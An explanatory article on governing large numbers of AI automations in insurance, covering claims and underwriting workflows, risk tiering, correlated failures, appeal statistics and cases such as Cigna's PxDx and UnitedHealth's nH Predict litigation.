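# Governing hundreds of AI automations in an organisation: controls, monitoring and human review

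## What AI automations are and why a firm with hundreds needs different controls

An AI automation is a workflow in which an AI model reads, classifies, drafts, recommends or decides, and software passes the result directly to the next step, such as changing a record, sending a letter or making a payment. A chatbot differs in that its output goes to the person using it, who can ignore it. Many AI automations only sort a shared mailbox, but some settle insurance claims.

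Insurers are a useful example because much of their work consists of reading documents and making decisions about customers. Claims handling starts when a customer reports a loss. The insurer establishes what happened, whether the policy covers it, how much it owes and whether the customer's account is honest, then pays or refuses. Underwriting comes earlier, when the insurer decides whether to take a customer on, at what premium and on what conditions. Either can end in an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer, such as refusing a claim, declining an application or raising a premium.

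### One claim, from email to payment

In this invented example, a washing machine hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The owner emails her insurer a rambling account of the evening, two photographs and a repairer's invoice for $1,150.

Software on the claims mailbox sends the email to an AI model, which labels it a new claim rather than a complaint or a question about an old one. Text recognition turns the invoice into characters, and the model extracts the policy number, date, cause and amount. The software looks up the policy, confirms that it was in force on that date and checks the amount against the limit. A second model compares the claim with past claims and returns a low fraud score. The first model then compares the customer's description of what happened with the policy wording and classifies the claim as a sudden escape of water that the policy covers. Finally, the software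 subtracts the $250 deductible, orders a payment of $900, sends a letter and closes the file.

Straight-through processing is the trade term for handling a case from start to finish without a person looking at it. The alternative is human review, in which a person examines a case and can change the outcome before it takes effect.

Real systems work in much the same way. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from the large German insurer Allianz, describes a process in which customers upload documents such as invoices, text recognition extracts the relevant information, and AI models check fields like the invoice date and compare them with the policy data. When the result is uncertain, the system sends the case to a person.

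Straight-through processing predates today's AI and can be done with a web form, tick boxes and a list of rules, provided the customer fills in the form. But customers and brokers write emails. According to S&P Global's *At ITC London 2026, AI makes insurance innovation a must‑have* (2026), some underwriting submissions still arrive as messy PDFs, long email chains and handwritten notes, which skilled staff then sort by hand. The most persuasive AI tools at that conference sorted the submissions and left the choice of risks to underwriters.

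### Rules, predictions, generated text and agents

The burst-hose claim passed through several kinds of machinery, and each needs a different sort of check.

The check that the policy was in force is a fixed rule. Anyone can read it, and the same input always gives the same answer. US insurance regulators distinguish such rules from AI in a survey definition reproduced by the trade publication Carrier Management (2024). Under that definition, an ordinary algorithm follows predetermined rules, while an AI system begins to recognise patterns that nobody specifically programmed into it. A workflow made only of fixed rules is therefore not an AI automation, though nearly every AI automation includes some.

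The fraud score comes from a predictive model that has learned from past claims which features tend to go with fraud. Somebody at the insurer chose the threshold above which a claim goes to an investigator. An auditor can learn very little from reading the model, so they have to check it by comparing its scores with which claims later turned out to be fraudulent.

A generative model, which produces text, did the reading in the example. Few firms train their own. Most buy access to one and instruct it in plain language, so a slightly different wording can produce a different answer. The model can also return an invoice date that appears nowhere on the invoice. Insurers surveyed by EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, ranked such inaccurate outputs, or hallucinations, first among their generative AI risks.

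In the burst-hose claim, a designer fixed the order of the steps in advance. An agent instead has a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses what to do next, such as asking the customer for a missing receipt, querying a weather service or ordering the payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* explains that many of these systems can trigger payments, document requests and customer notices. A wrong step may therefore have consequences before anyone reads the output.

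Errors can also pass between different kinds of components. If the generative model misreads the date of the burst hose as a day before the policy began, the fixed rule will correctly refuse the claim based on the wrong date. Testing the rule alone would not reveal the problem.

### Who builds them, and how many there are

A low-code platform lets staff who are not programmers build automations from ready-made parts. A claims supervisor might connect a "when an email arrives" block to one that calls an AI model, type a paragraph of instructions, and send the result to the claims system. This can take an afternoon, and the IT department may never hear of it.

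Microsoft, which sells platforms for building agents, reports that non-technical employees made many of the agents now in use at the world's largest companies. *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) draws on Microsoft's own usage records and reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with low-code or no-code tools in November 2025. An agent counts as active if it is in production and has run at least once, or answered at least one user, in 28 days. The figure therefore shows that low-code building has reached nearly every large firm, but it shows very little about how much work the agents do. Microsoft also reports, from a survey of data security professionals, that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents.

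Gartner (2026), an advisory firm, predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That would be ten-thousandfold growth in three years, which is too implausible to plan around. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for their agents, which is easier to believe.

Financial firms have also adopted AI quickly, though mostly without handing over decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings mostly rest on 105 fuller replies. Among those, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions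 that people make. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The 2% figure in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) can't be used to show a trend, because it measured the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions.

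Figures for AI use among insurers depend on what each survey counts. EIOPA received responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64% of the reported uses are internal tools, such as those that extract data from invoices. NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance Policies* (2025), testimony from the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it. Those figures come from surveys dating from 2022 to 2025.

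A survey by the software vendor Camunda is consistent with EIOPA's. It found that 11% of agent projects reached production last year and that 81% of insurers mainly deploy chatbots and assistants, according to a summary in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance AI Is Stuck in Low-Risk Mode*. Camunda sells software meant to move agent projects into production, so its figures warrant some caution.

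Still, Allianz, a big insurer, already has more than 900 AI use cases on its internal register worldwide (Allianz, 2026). One use case may cover several automations, or only a search tool for call-centre staff, so the register does not count automated decisions.

### What the person still decides

Allianz has published enough about three of its systems to show how differently a firm can divide the work.

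Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and paid simple claims within a few hours. Staff handle the cases in which the system is uncertain. They also check regular samples and take over whenever a customer complains, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*. The same document states that employees remain the final decision-makers across Allianz's AI systems. For a payment that nobody checks before it goes out, this can only mean that somebody may overrule it later, which is a useful safeguard but not human review. Allianz does not say in either account whether the pet system can refuse a claim by itself.

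The Australian system, Project Nemo, involves a person in every case. It handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven agents process one such claim. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Others check the cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud, and another works out the payment. The last agent writes a summary for a claims professional, who relies largely on it to make the payment decision, less than five minutes after the customer filed. Possible rejections go to experienced handlers.

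A third tool, Insurance Copilot, only makes recommendations. Allianz says the claims handler verifies the information and decides both coverage and payout. Underwriting agents elsewhere tend to work the same way. PYMNTS describes insurers testing agents that read brokers' submissions and flag gaps before a human underwriter makes the final decision.

All of this comes from the companies themselves. Allianz's published results concern speed, such as an 80% cut in processing time for Nemo, and don't show whether the decisions were correct.

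### Why three hundred is different from one

A firm with one AI automation can give it a careful owner, a named person who is responsible for its purpose, results and retirement, and who will probably notice when something looks odd. Microsoft observes that with hundreds, many organisations struggle to say how many agents they run, who owns them and what data they access.

Small risks also add up across hundreds of automations. Suppose a firm runs 300, and each has a 1% chance per month of developing a fault that goes unnoticed at first, beyond the occasional mistakes every automation makes. The firm should expect three new faults a month (300 × 0.01). If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in any given month is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Faults also accumulate until they are found. If each takes six months on average to discover, about 17 automations will be faulty on a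 typical day.

Checking every automation equally thoroughly is a poor use of staff time. One day of checking per automation per month would occupy about fourteen full-time staff, who would spend most of their days on mailbox sorters. Each automation therefore needs a risk tier (low, medium or high), which is based on the harm it could do and determines which controls it must have.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that automations fail independently. Automations in one firm often call the same AI model, read the same customer database and run on the same platform, so one change can disrupt many of them together. Suppose the 300 automations fall into ten groups of 30, each group shares a model, and each group has a 1% chance a month of failing as a whole. The average is still three faults a month, but about nine months in ten have no faults, and in the others at least one whole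 group of 30 fails at once. A manager who saw only the fault-free months would reasonably conclude that the controls were working.

It is hard to say how strongly real failures cluster inside a firm, but the conditions for clustering exist. Lewis Silkin reports that in the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that matter most to the business, and three companies accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with suppliers of AI models. Those shares are across many firms, and the concentration could well be higher within a single firm that has standardised on one platform. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA now expects firms to understand their reliance on a single model, and that it found some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

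### An invented insurer

The insurer that received the burst-hose claim runs 300 AI automations, with 240 in the low tier, 45 in the medium tier and 15 in the high tier. Every figure for this insurer is an assumption. If the 1% monthly risk applies to each automation independently, about four in five faults will occur in the low tier, where they do little damage. Even so, the chance that at least one of the 15 high-tier automations develops a fault within a year is about 84%.

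One of those 15 decides 40,000 household claims a year, paying 32,000 and refusing 8,000. It makes mistakes even when nothing is broken, and the table shows their number and cost before any human review.

| | Payments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions a year | 640 | 400 |
| Cost of each wrong decision | $400 | $3,000 |
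| Cost of errors a year | $256,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of reviewing one case | $12 | $30 |

Human review at this insurer finds and corrects 60% of the automation's errors, though real catch rates depend a lot on how a firm organises the work. A refusal costs more to review than a payment because the reviewer must recheck the policy wording and the evidence. Refusals make up a fifth of the decisions but about 82% of the cost of errors, and the automation wrongly refuses more than one customer a day.

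## How automated claims decisions go wrong without human review

The invented insurer's 400 wrong refusals and 640 wrong payments a year could come from several faults. Each fault leaves a different trace in the records, and most of these traces are visible before any customer complains.

The best-documented cases come from US health insurance, where journalists, senators and a federal watchdog have obtained insurers' internal records. Many concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health cover that Americans get from age 65. These insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Disputes are common over post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation a patient needs after leaving hospital.

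### One wrong rule, repeated

An automation that misapplies a policy gets every affected claim wrong until somebody changes it, whereas a claims handler who makes the same mistake gets only her own cases wrong, and a colleague may notice. Suppose the invented insurer tells its model to refuse gradual leaks, and the model treats any hose that ran for more than an hour as a gradual leak. If 3% of the 40,000 household claims fit that description, the insurer wrongly refuses another 1,200 customers a year, compared with 30 for a handler who makes the same mistake and decides 1,000 claims a year.

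One rule in an automated system can affect thousands of claims. Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx, which matches procedures with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, for which it had been paying every claim without review. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023, Cigna expected that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had once covered, and save it about $2.4 million. Cigna went ahead and added the test. The documents don't show that the rule was wrong, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, says it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But if the rule was wrong for one in ten of the 17,800 claims, it would have led to about 1,780 wrong refusals a year.

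A fault like this appears as a jump in refusals for the same reason, starting on the day somebody changed a rule, an instruction or a model. The overall refusal rate is a much weaker signal. In the leaking-hose example it rises only from 20% to 23%, which a manager could easily attribute to a wet winter.

### Refusing because a document is missing or unreadable

When text recognition can't read a blurred photograph of an invoice, it leaves the amount blank. The next rule treats that blank the same way as an invoice the customer never sent. If the rule is "no proof of loss, no payment", the system refuses the claim when it should have asked the customer for a better photograph. This can happen simply because the designer forgot to include a step that asks for the document.

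When the inspector general of the US health department published two critical studies in June 2026, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that missing documentation can explain some refusals. It said some appeals succeed because a doctor's office supplies information it had left out, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. That is plausible, and it would mean that some of the original decisions were reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. The patient still has to wait, though. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the average delay after an initial refusal at five to six days.

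An insurer can find this fault by comparing refusal rates for each way of submitting a claim. If the automation refuses customers who send photographs much more often than those who fill in a web form, it is probably failing to read the photographs. Appeals that succeed as soon as the customer resends one document point to the same problem.

### A prediction that becomes a limit

A model can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about most individuals. Suppose it correctly estimates that the median patient with a broken leg needs 20 days in a nursing facility. If an insurer applies that estimate to every such patient and stops paying on day 20, about half of them will lose payment while they still need care.

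Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of doing this with a tool called nH Predict. The tool, from its subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length (less than five hours for a single 20-day stay), and that staff who missed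 the target risked discipline.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. Its Optum division says that nH Predict is a care-support tool and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary. UnitedHealthcare has called the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the refusal, but denies any liability.

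No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's insurance claim. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the plaintiffs' legal claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025). ArentFox Schiff explains that these two depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's own policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A plaintiff can therefore win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate, if UnitedHealth used it in place of those staff and physicians.

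In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to January 2017, before nH Predict was in use. They include performance reviews and pay data for the staff who worked on these claims, which could show whether reviewers' incentives left them free to disagree with the tool. The case is still some way from trial. On September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses. Three days later UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

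National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the principles behind the March order apply widely to other types of insurance. According to Mondaq, the association of US state insurance regulators holds that existing state law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside supplier makes the decision. A home insurer could make the same mistake by treating a model's estimate of a repair bill as the most it will pay.

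If an automated system treated its estimate of a repair bill as a cap, the mistake would be visible in the payments. Actual repair bills vary around an estimate, and some are far above it. Capped payments bunch at or just below the estimate, and the high ones disappear. If the insurer trains its next model on the capped payments, the next estimate will be lower.

### Signatures from people who don't open the file

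In Cigna's PxDx system, an algorithm flagged mismatches between procedures and diagnoses. A Cigna doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees whom ProPublica interviewed. Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that average. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 requests would have taken 25,000 hours.

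Batch signing was attractive because it made refusing small claims profitable. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small bill was cheaper, so the cost of human review unintentionally protected patients with small claims until batch signing removed most of that cost.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of those patients. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test as "not medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. The second refusal is a warning that human review can also fail, because that doctor had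 reviewed his individual case.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it is "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that nobody loses care, since the review happens after treatment. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so its figures don't give a refusal rate. They also don't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.

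The litigation has not settled these points either. The Hospitalist reports that patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that it broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people.

Cigna's PxDx follows a list of fixed rules, so it falls outside the definition of an AI automation, but a generative model could also send refusals to doctors for signature. A law that allows only a person to refuse claims would not necessarily prevent this. Many states already required a company doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds, and at Cigna a doctor signed them.

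Batch signing is easy to detect if the claims system records what reviewers do. Reviewers who batch-sign finish cases in seconds, never open the attachments, and almost never override the automation's output. An override rate near zero could also mean that the automation is nearly always right, so a manager needs to interpret it alongside review times and whether reviewers opened the attachments.

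### When refusals rise as automation arrives

Most reviewers fall between van Terheyden's independent doctor and a person signing 50 refusals at once. They open the file, but they see the software's recommendation first. Showing that the software has changed their decisions is much harder.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the largest investigation so far. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage customers. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several projects to automate the review process. When it tested one automated model in early 2021, reviews became faster and refusals increased. According to its minutes, an internal committee attributed the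 increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review".

When refusals rise after an insurer automates claims review, the reason may be that the software searches every page of a medical record and finds grounds for refusal that a hurried nurse overlooked. It will find overlooked reasons to approve only if somebody has asked it to look for them. The rise in refusals can't show whether the new decisions are better or worse, so somebody has to re-examine a sample of the cases.

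The staff did not claim to have shown that software caused the rise. They wrote that the data were troubling regardless of whether the refusals came from predictive technology or human discretion, and that their evidence did not show how far Humana used automation to refuse requests. An insurer can also refuse many more people without changing its refusal rate. At CVS the rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests that needed authorization grew by 57.5%, while the number of customers grew by roughly 40%.

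All three insurers insisted that human reviewers made every final refusal. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), two senators, one from each party, wrote that staff may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations. They asked whether the company still bars AI from making final refusals and how it stops predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians. According to newer figures in the letter, UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of requests for nursing facilities in June 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2022, so the higher level of refusals had lasted.

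### Wrong payments that nobody reports

A customer who receives $900 for a $600 repair rarely reports the error. Overpayments can happen without fraud, such as when the software misreads a decimal point, counts a repair that the invoice lists twice or fails to subtract a deductible. Without its own checks, the invented insurer would hear about almost none of these overpayments.

Fraud is worse because fraudsters adapt. Someone can photograph a dry kitchen floor, use an image generator to add water damage, and attach a forged invoice. Text recognition reads a forged invoice as easily as a real one. The fraud model compares the claim with past claims, most of which date from before such forgeries were easy to make, and may find nothing unusual. Once a trick has worked, it will probably keep working, because the automation treats the next claim the same way. Suppose a group sends the invented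 insurer 20 such claims a week and collects $900 for each. The loss is $936,000 a year, more than three times the cost of all the other wrong payments, although the fraudulent claims make up only about 3% of payments.

The insurer's own records can make missed fraud harder to correct. When a forged claim goes undetected, it is recorded as honest, and the next version of the fraud model learns to treat similar claims as safe.

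Comparing claims can expose forgery in claims that look fine individually. The same photograph may appear under two names, or several customers may share a bank account or an invoice template. Claims may also cluster just below the threshold for human review. A careful forger avoids all of these patterns, so an insurer must also investigate some paid claims that raised no suspicion to learn its true rate of wrong payments.

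Insurers look for wrong approvals when enough money is at stake. The Senate staff found that CVS had tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and had concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought it should refuse. CVS called these "mistake" approvals, but that was its own view, and nobody independent had checked the cases. For wrong refusals, insurers may be tempted to rely on customers to complain.

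### Why appeals are a poor alarm

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of refusals for nursing facility care. Insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed, and 97% of those made by naviHealth. The study covers only June 2024, but it includes 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage customers, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026). HHS OIG's summary does not attribute the refusals to AI.

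This does not mean that 95% of all the refusals were wrong, although the plaintiffs in the Lokken case make a similar inference. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from their complaint and is the share of challenged refusals that UnitedHealth reversed. The same complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, there are no appeal results to show whether refusals were wrong for the other 99.8% of patients.

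The table shows how little can be learned from the appeals about how many refusals were wrong. It assumes that every appeal reached the right result. The lower end of each range assumes that every refusal that wasn't appealed was right, and the upper end assumes that every one was wrong. The first three rows use KFF's figures from the inspector general's studies, and the last row uses HEALTH CARE un-covered's figures for 2023.

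| Type of refusal | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 12% | Over 80% | About 10% to 98% |

Even the lower ends are uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. AHIP says a doctor may have added a missing document. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant them, because any refusal it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt its public quality rating. If so, a 95% success rate partly reflects how insurers respond to appeals, which makes it a less reliable guide to how many refusals were wrong.

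The people who appeal are also not a random sample. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused customers who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly refused customers who appeal. If every appeal reaches the right result, then

success rate = *ew* ÷ (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

The success rate of appeals equals the error rate *e* only when *w* and *r* are equal, that is, when wrongly and rightly refused customers are equally likely to appeal. In practice, people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate above the error rate.

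At the invented insurer, 400 of the 8,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose 10% of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 1% of the correctly refused ones. If every appeal is decided correctly, 40 succeed and 76 fail. The success rate is 34%, almost seven times the true error rate of 5%.

Now suppose a fault doubles the wrong refusals to 800 while the total stays at 8,000. At the same time, the insurer introduces a vaguer refusal letter, and only 5% of wrongly refused customers appeal. Again 40 appeals succeed, and this time 72 fail, so the success rate is 36%. A manager who watched only the appeals would see almost no change, even though another 400 customers a year were losing money the insurer owed them.

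Patients also seem more likely to appeal when more money is at stake. KFF reports that the average Medicare payment was $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for a nursing facility. The appeal rates fall in the same order. Cigna, whose PxDx list mostly covered tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The comparison is rough because the patient groups differ, but it suggests that a household insurer refusing a $900 claim should expect very few appeals.

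A low appeal rate can also mislead people outside the insurer. In May 2023 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about PxDx, citing figures in which about 80% of appealed refusals were reversed. According to ProPublica, she reasoned that if Cigna's figures were similar, PxDx was making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should have covered. Her conclusion may be right, but few people appeal, and an 80% reversal rate among their cases is compatible with almost any error rate among the rest.

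Finally, an insurer may be able to predict who will appeal. According to the Senate staff, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could identify which refusals of post-acute care were likely to be appealed, and which of those appeals were likely to succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes before sending the refusal letter. It could also approve care only for the patients who were likely to appeal. Appeals would then fall, but other patients would still be wrongly refused.

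## How automated underwriting decisions go wrong without human review

Underwriting mistakes are harder to see than wrongly refused claims, where the customer at least knows that she has lost something. When an insurer accepts a bad risk, meaning a customer whose likely claims are too high for the premium, it may take years for the claims to arrive and reveal the mistake. The insurer never finds out that it has declined a good risk, because that customer buys cover elsewhere or goes without.

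Suppose another of the invented insurer's high-tier automations decides 60,000 home insurance applications a year and declines 6,000. If 1,500 of the declined applicants would each have brought in $150 a year in profit, the insurer loses $225,000 a year. Its records would look the same if all 6,000 declines had been correct.

An underwriting model trained on past cases learns only from customers the insurer accepted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the true outcome of a case. Let *X* be the facts on an application, *Y* = 1 mean the customer would make a large claim, and *D* = 1 mean the insurer accepted her. The insurer wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of a large claim given the facts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance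 given the same facts, but only among applicants the insurer accepted.

The difference matters most when the person choosing knew something that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this complication using the example of judges. In underwriting, someone might phone the owners of old houses, accept only those who have replaced the wiring, and never write down why. Old houses then look safe in the data, and a model trained on that data will accept them without anyone phoning the owners.

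An automation that wrongly declines acceptable risks can keep doing so indefinitely. If the automation declines every house with a flat roof, the insurer collects no more claims data on flat roofs, so the next model has no evidence for changing the rule.

### Misread submissions and invented facts

A commercial submission may include an application form, an inspection report, several years of accounts and a broker's email. An automation can misread any of them, or read them correctly and then look up the wrong thing.

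In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI models on 300 tasks at a fictional commercial insurer. One difficult task was deciding whether an applicant counted as a small business. The answer depended on a 2012 industry code, but the agent could look up only the 2022 code directly and had to convert it using two other tables. An agent that skips the conversion can still produce a plausible answer.

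The best model answered about 90% of the tasks correctly, and the worst answered 30%. These scores overstate the models' reliability. When the researchers ran two of the best models up to four times on each task, the share of tasks the models got right every time was roughly 20% lower than the share they got right on a single run. All 13 models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Another AI model played the underwriter asking the questions, so the test only approximates office work.

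In 58% to 66% of cases, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products that the fictional insurer didn't sell when asked which other insurance to offer an applicant. These products were common in the industry, so the models had probably relied on general knowledge. In the same way, a model could record a sprinkler system in a warehouse because most similar warehouses have one. Accuracy also fell when the insurer's rules led to a surprising answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly all of the least surprising tasks correctly, compared with 66% of the most surprising ones.

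A second AI model can catch some of these errors. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested an agent on 500 commercial cases, first alone and then with a critic that checked its draft against the documents. The agent alone made ungrounded claims in 11.3% of cases, missed at least one risk factor in 35% and would have accepted 18 risky applicants. With the critic, those figures fell to 3.8%, 12% and 5 applicants.

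Because experienced underwriters had already decided every case, Roy and Singh could also count wrong declines, which an insurer can't do from its own records. Wrong declines fell from 2% to 1%. The study treated the underwriters' decisions as correct, so it could not show whether the agent was ever right when they were wrong.

### Applicants and brokers who learn which answers pass

A broker who submits hundreds of applications can work out the thresholds an automation uses. Suppose an insurer sends homes with roofs over 20 years old to an underwriter and approves the rest automatically. A broker notices that applications are approved faster when the roof age is given as 19, and starts entering 19 for older roofs. The insurer then accepts more and more homes with old roofs, while the average roof age in its data falls. As with forged claims, the warning sign is a cluster of values just under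 the limit, especially from one broker.

Many life insurers now approve some applicants without medical tests. The Society of Actuaries (2019) describes a "sentinel effect", in which applicants who expect a medical exam disclose more on the form. Applicants are likely to be less honest once they learn that they may avoid the exam.

*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) reports that 40% of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the audits studied had not disclosed their tobacco use. Seeman and Herzog work for Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). The study had no comparison group of applicants who expected a test from the start, so the 40% doesn't show how much lying was caused by the lack of an exam. The share rose over time across the dataset, but within individual programmes it fell about as often as it rose, so much of the increase may come from new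 insurers joining the data.

### Unfair discrimination through stand-in variables

An automation can treat a group unfairly even when its data doesn't record who belongs to that group, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity and a credit score for income.

Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* names credit-based scoring tools as one of the main reasons automated life insurance programmes put applicants in a stricter risk class than a full medical assessment would. Munich Re doesn't report who these applicants were, so this isn't evidence of discrimination against any particular group, but it does show how insurers that rely on an indirect measure of risk can penalise people for a risk they don't have.

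Unfairness is hard to measure when outcomes are known only for accepted applicants, a problem called selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes comparing groups using only those applicants as the naive approach. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and 900 in each are good risks. The automation accepts 800 from the first district and 500 from the second. In both, 2% of those accepted turn out to be bad risks, so a check on accepted applicants finds no difference. But the automation has turned away 116 good risks in the first district and 410 in the second.

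The insurer can compare the acceptance rates, 80% and 50%, without knowing any outcomes, and the gap would show that something needs explaining. But it would not show whether the second district was riskier. Predicting outcomes for the declined applicants doesn't solve this either, because the predictions come from the same incomplete data and can make the bias worse.

### One error across a whole book of policies

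After correcting a faulty underwriting rule, an insurer usually still has to honour the cover it has already promised at the wrong price. In claims handling, by contrast, correcting a faulty rule immediately stops the harm to new claimants.

Suppose an insurer's automation starts recording timber-frame homes as brick and undercharges 3,000 homeowners by $200 each a year. On one-year policies, the shortfall is $600,000, and the insurer can correct the price at renewal. An equivalent mistake on 3,000 life policies with premiums fixed for 20 years would create a shortfall of $12 million, before allowing for customers who cancel or die.

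The insurer would also misjudge how much it could lose in a single event. It might believe it insures 50 timber-framed houses near a forest when it insures 500, and buy too little reinsurance against a wildfire.

### Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage

In traditional life underwriting, an applicant has a medical exam and gives blood and urine samples, and the insurer may ask her doctor for a statement. The insurer then either declines her or puts her in a risk class, which determines her premium. Accelerated underwriting waives the exam and samples for applicants who appear to be good risks. The insurer relies instead on the application form and on data such as prescription and driving records.

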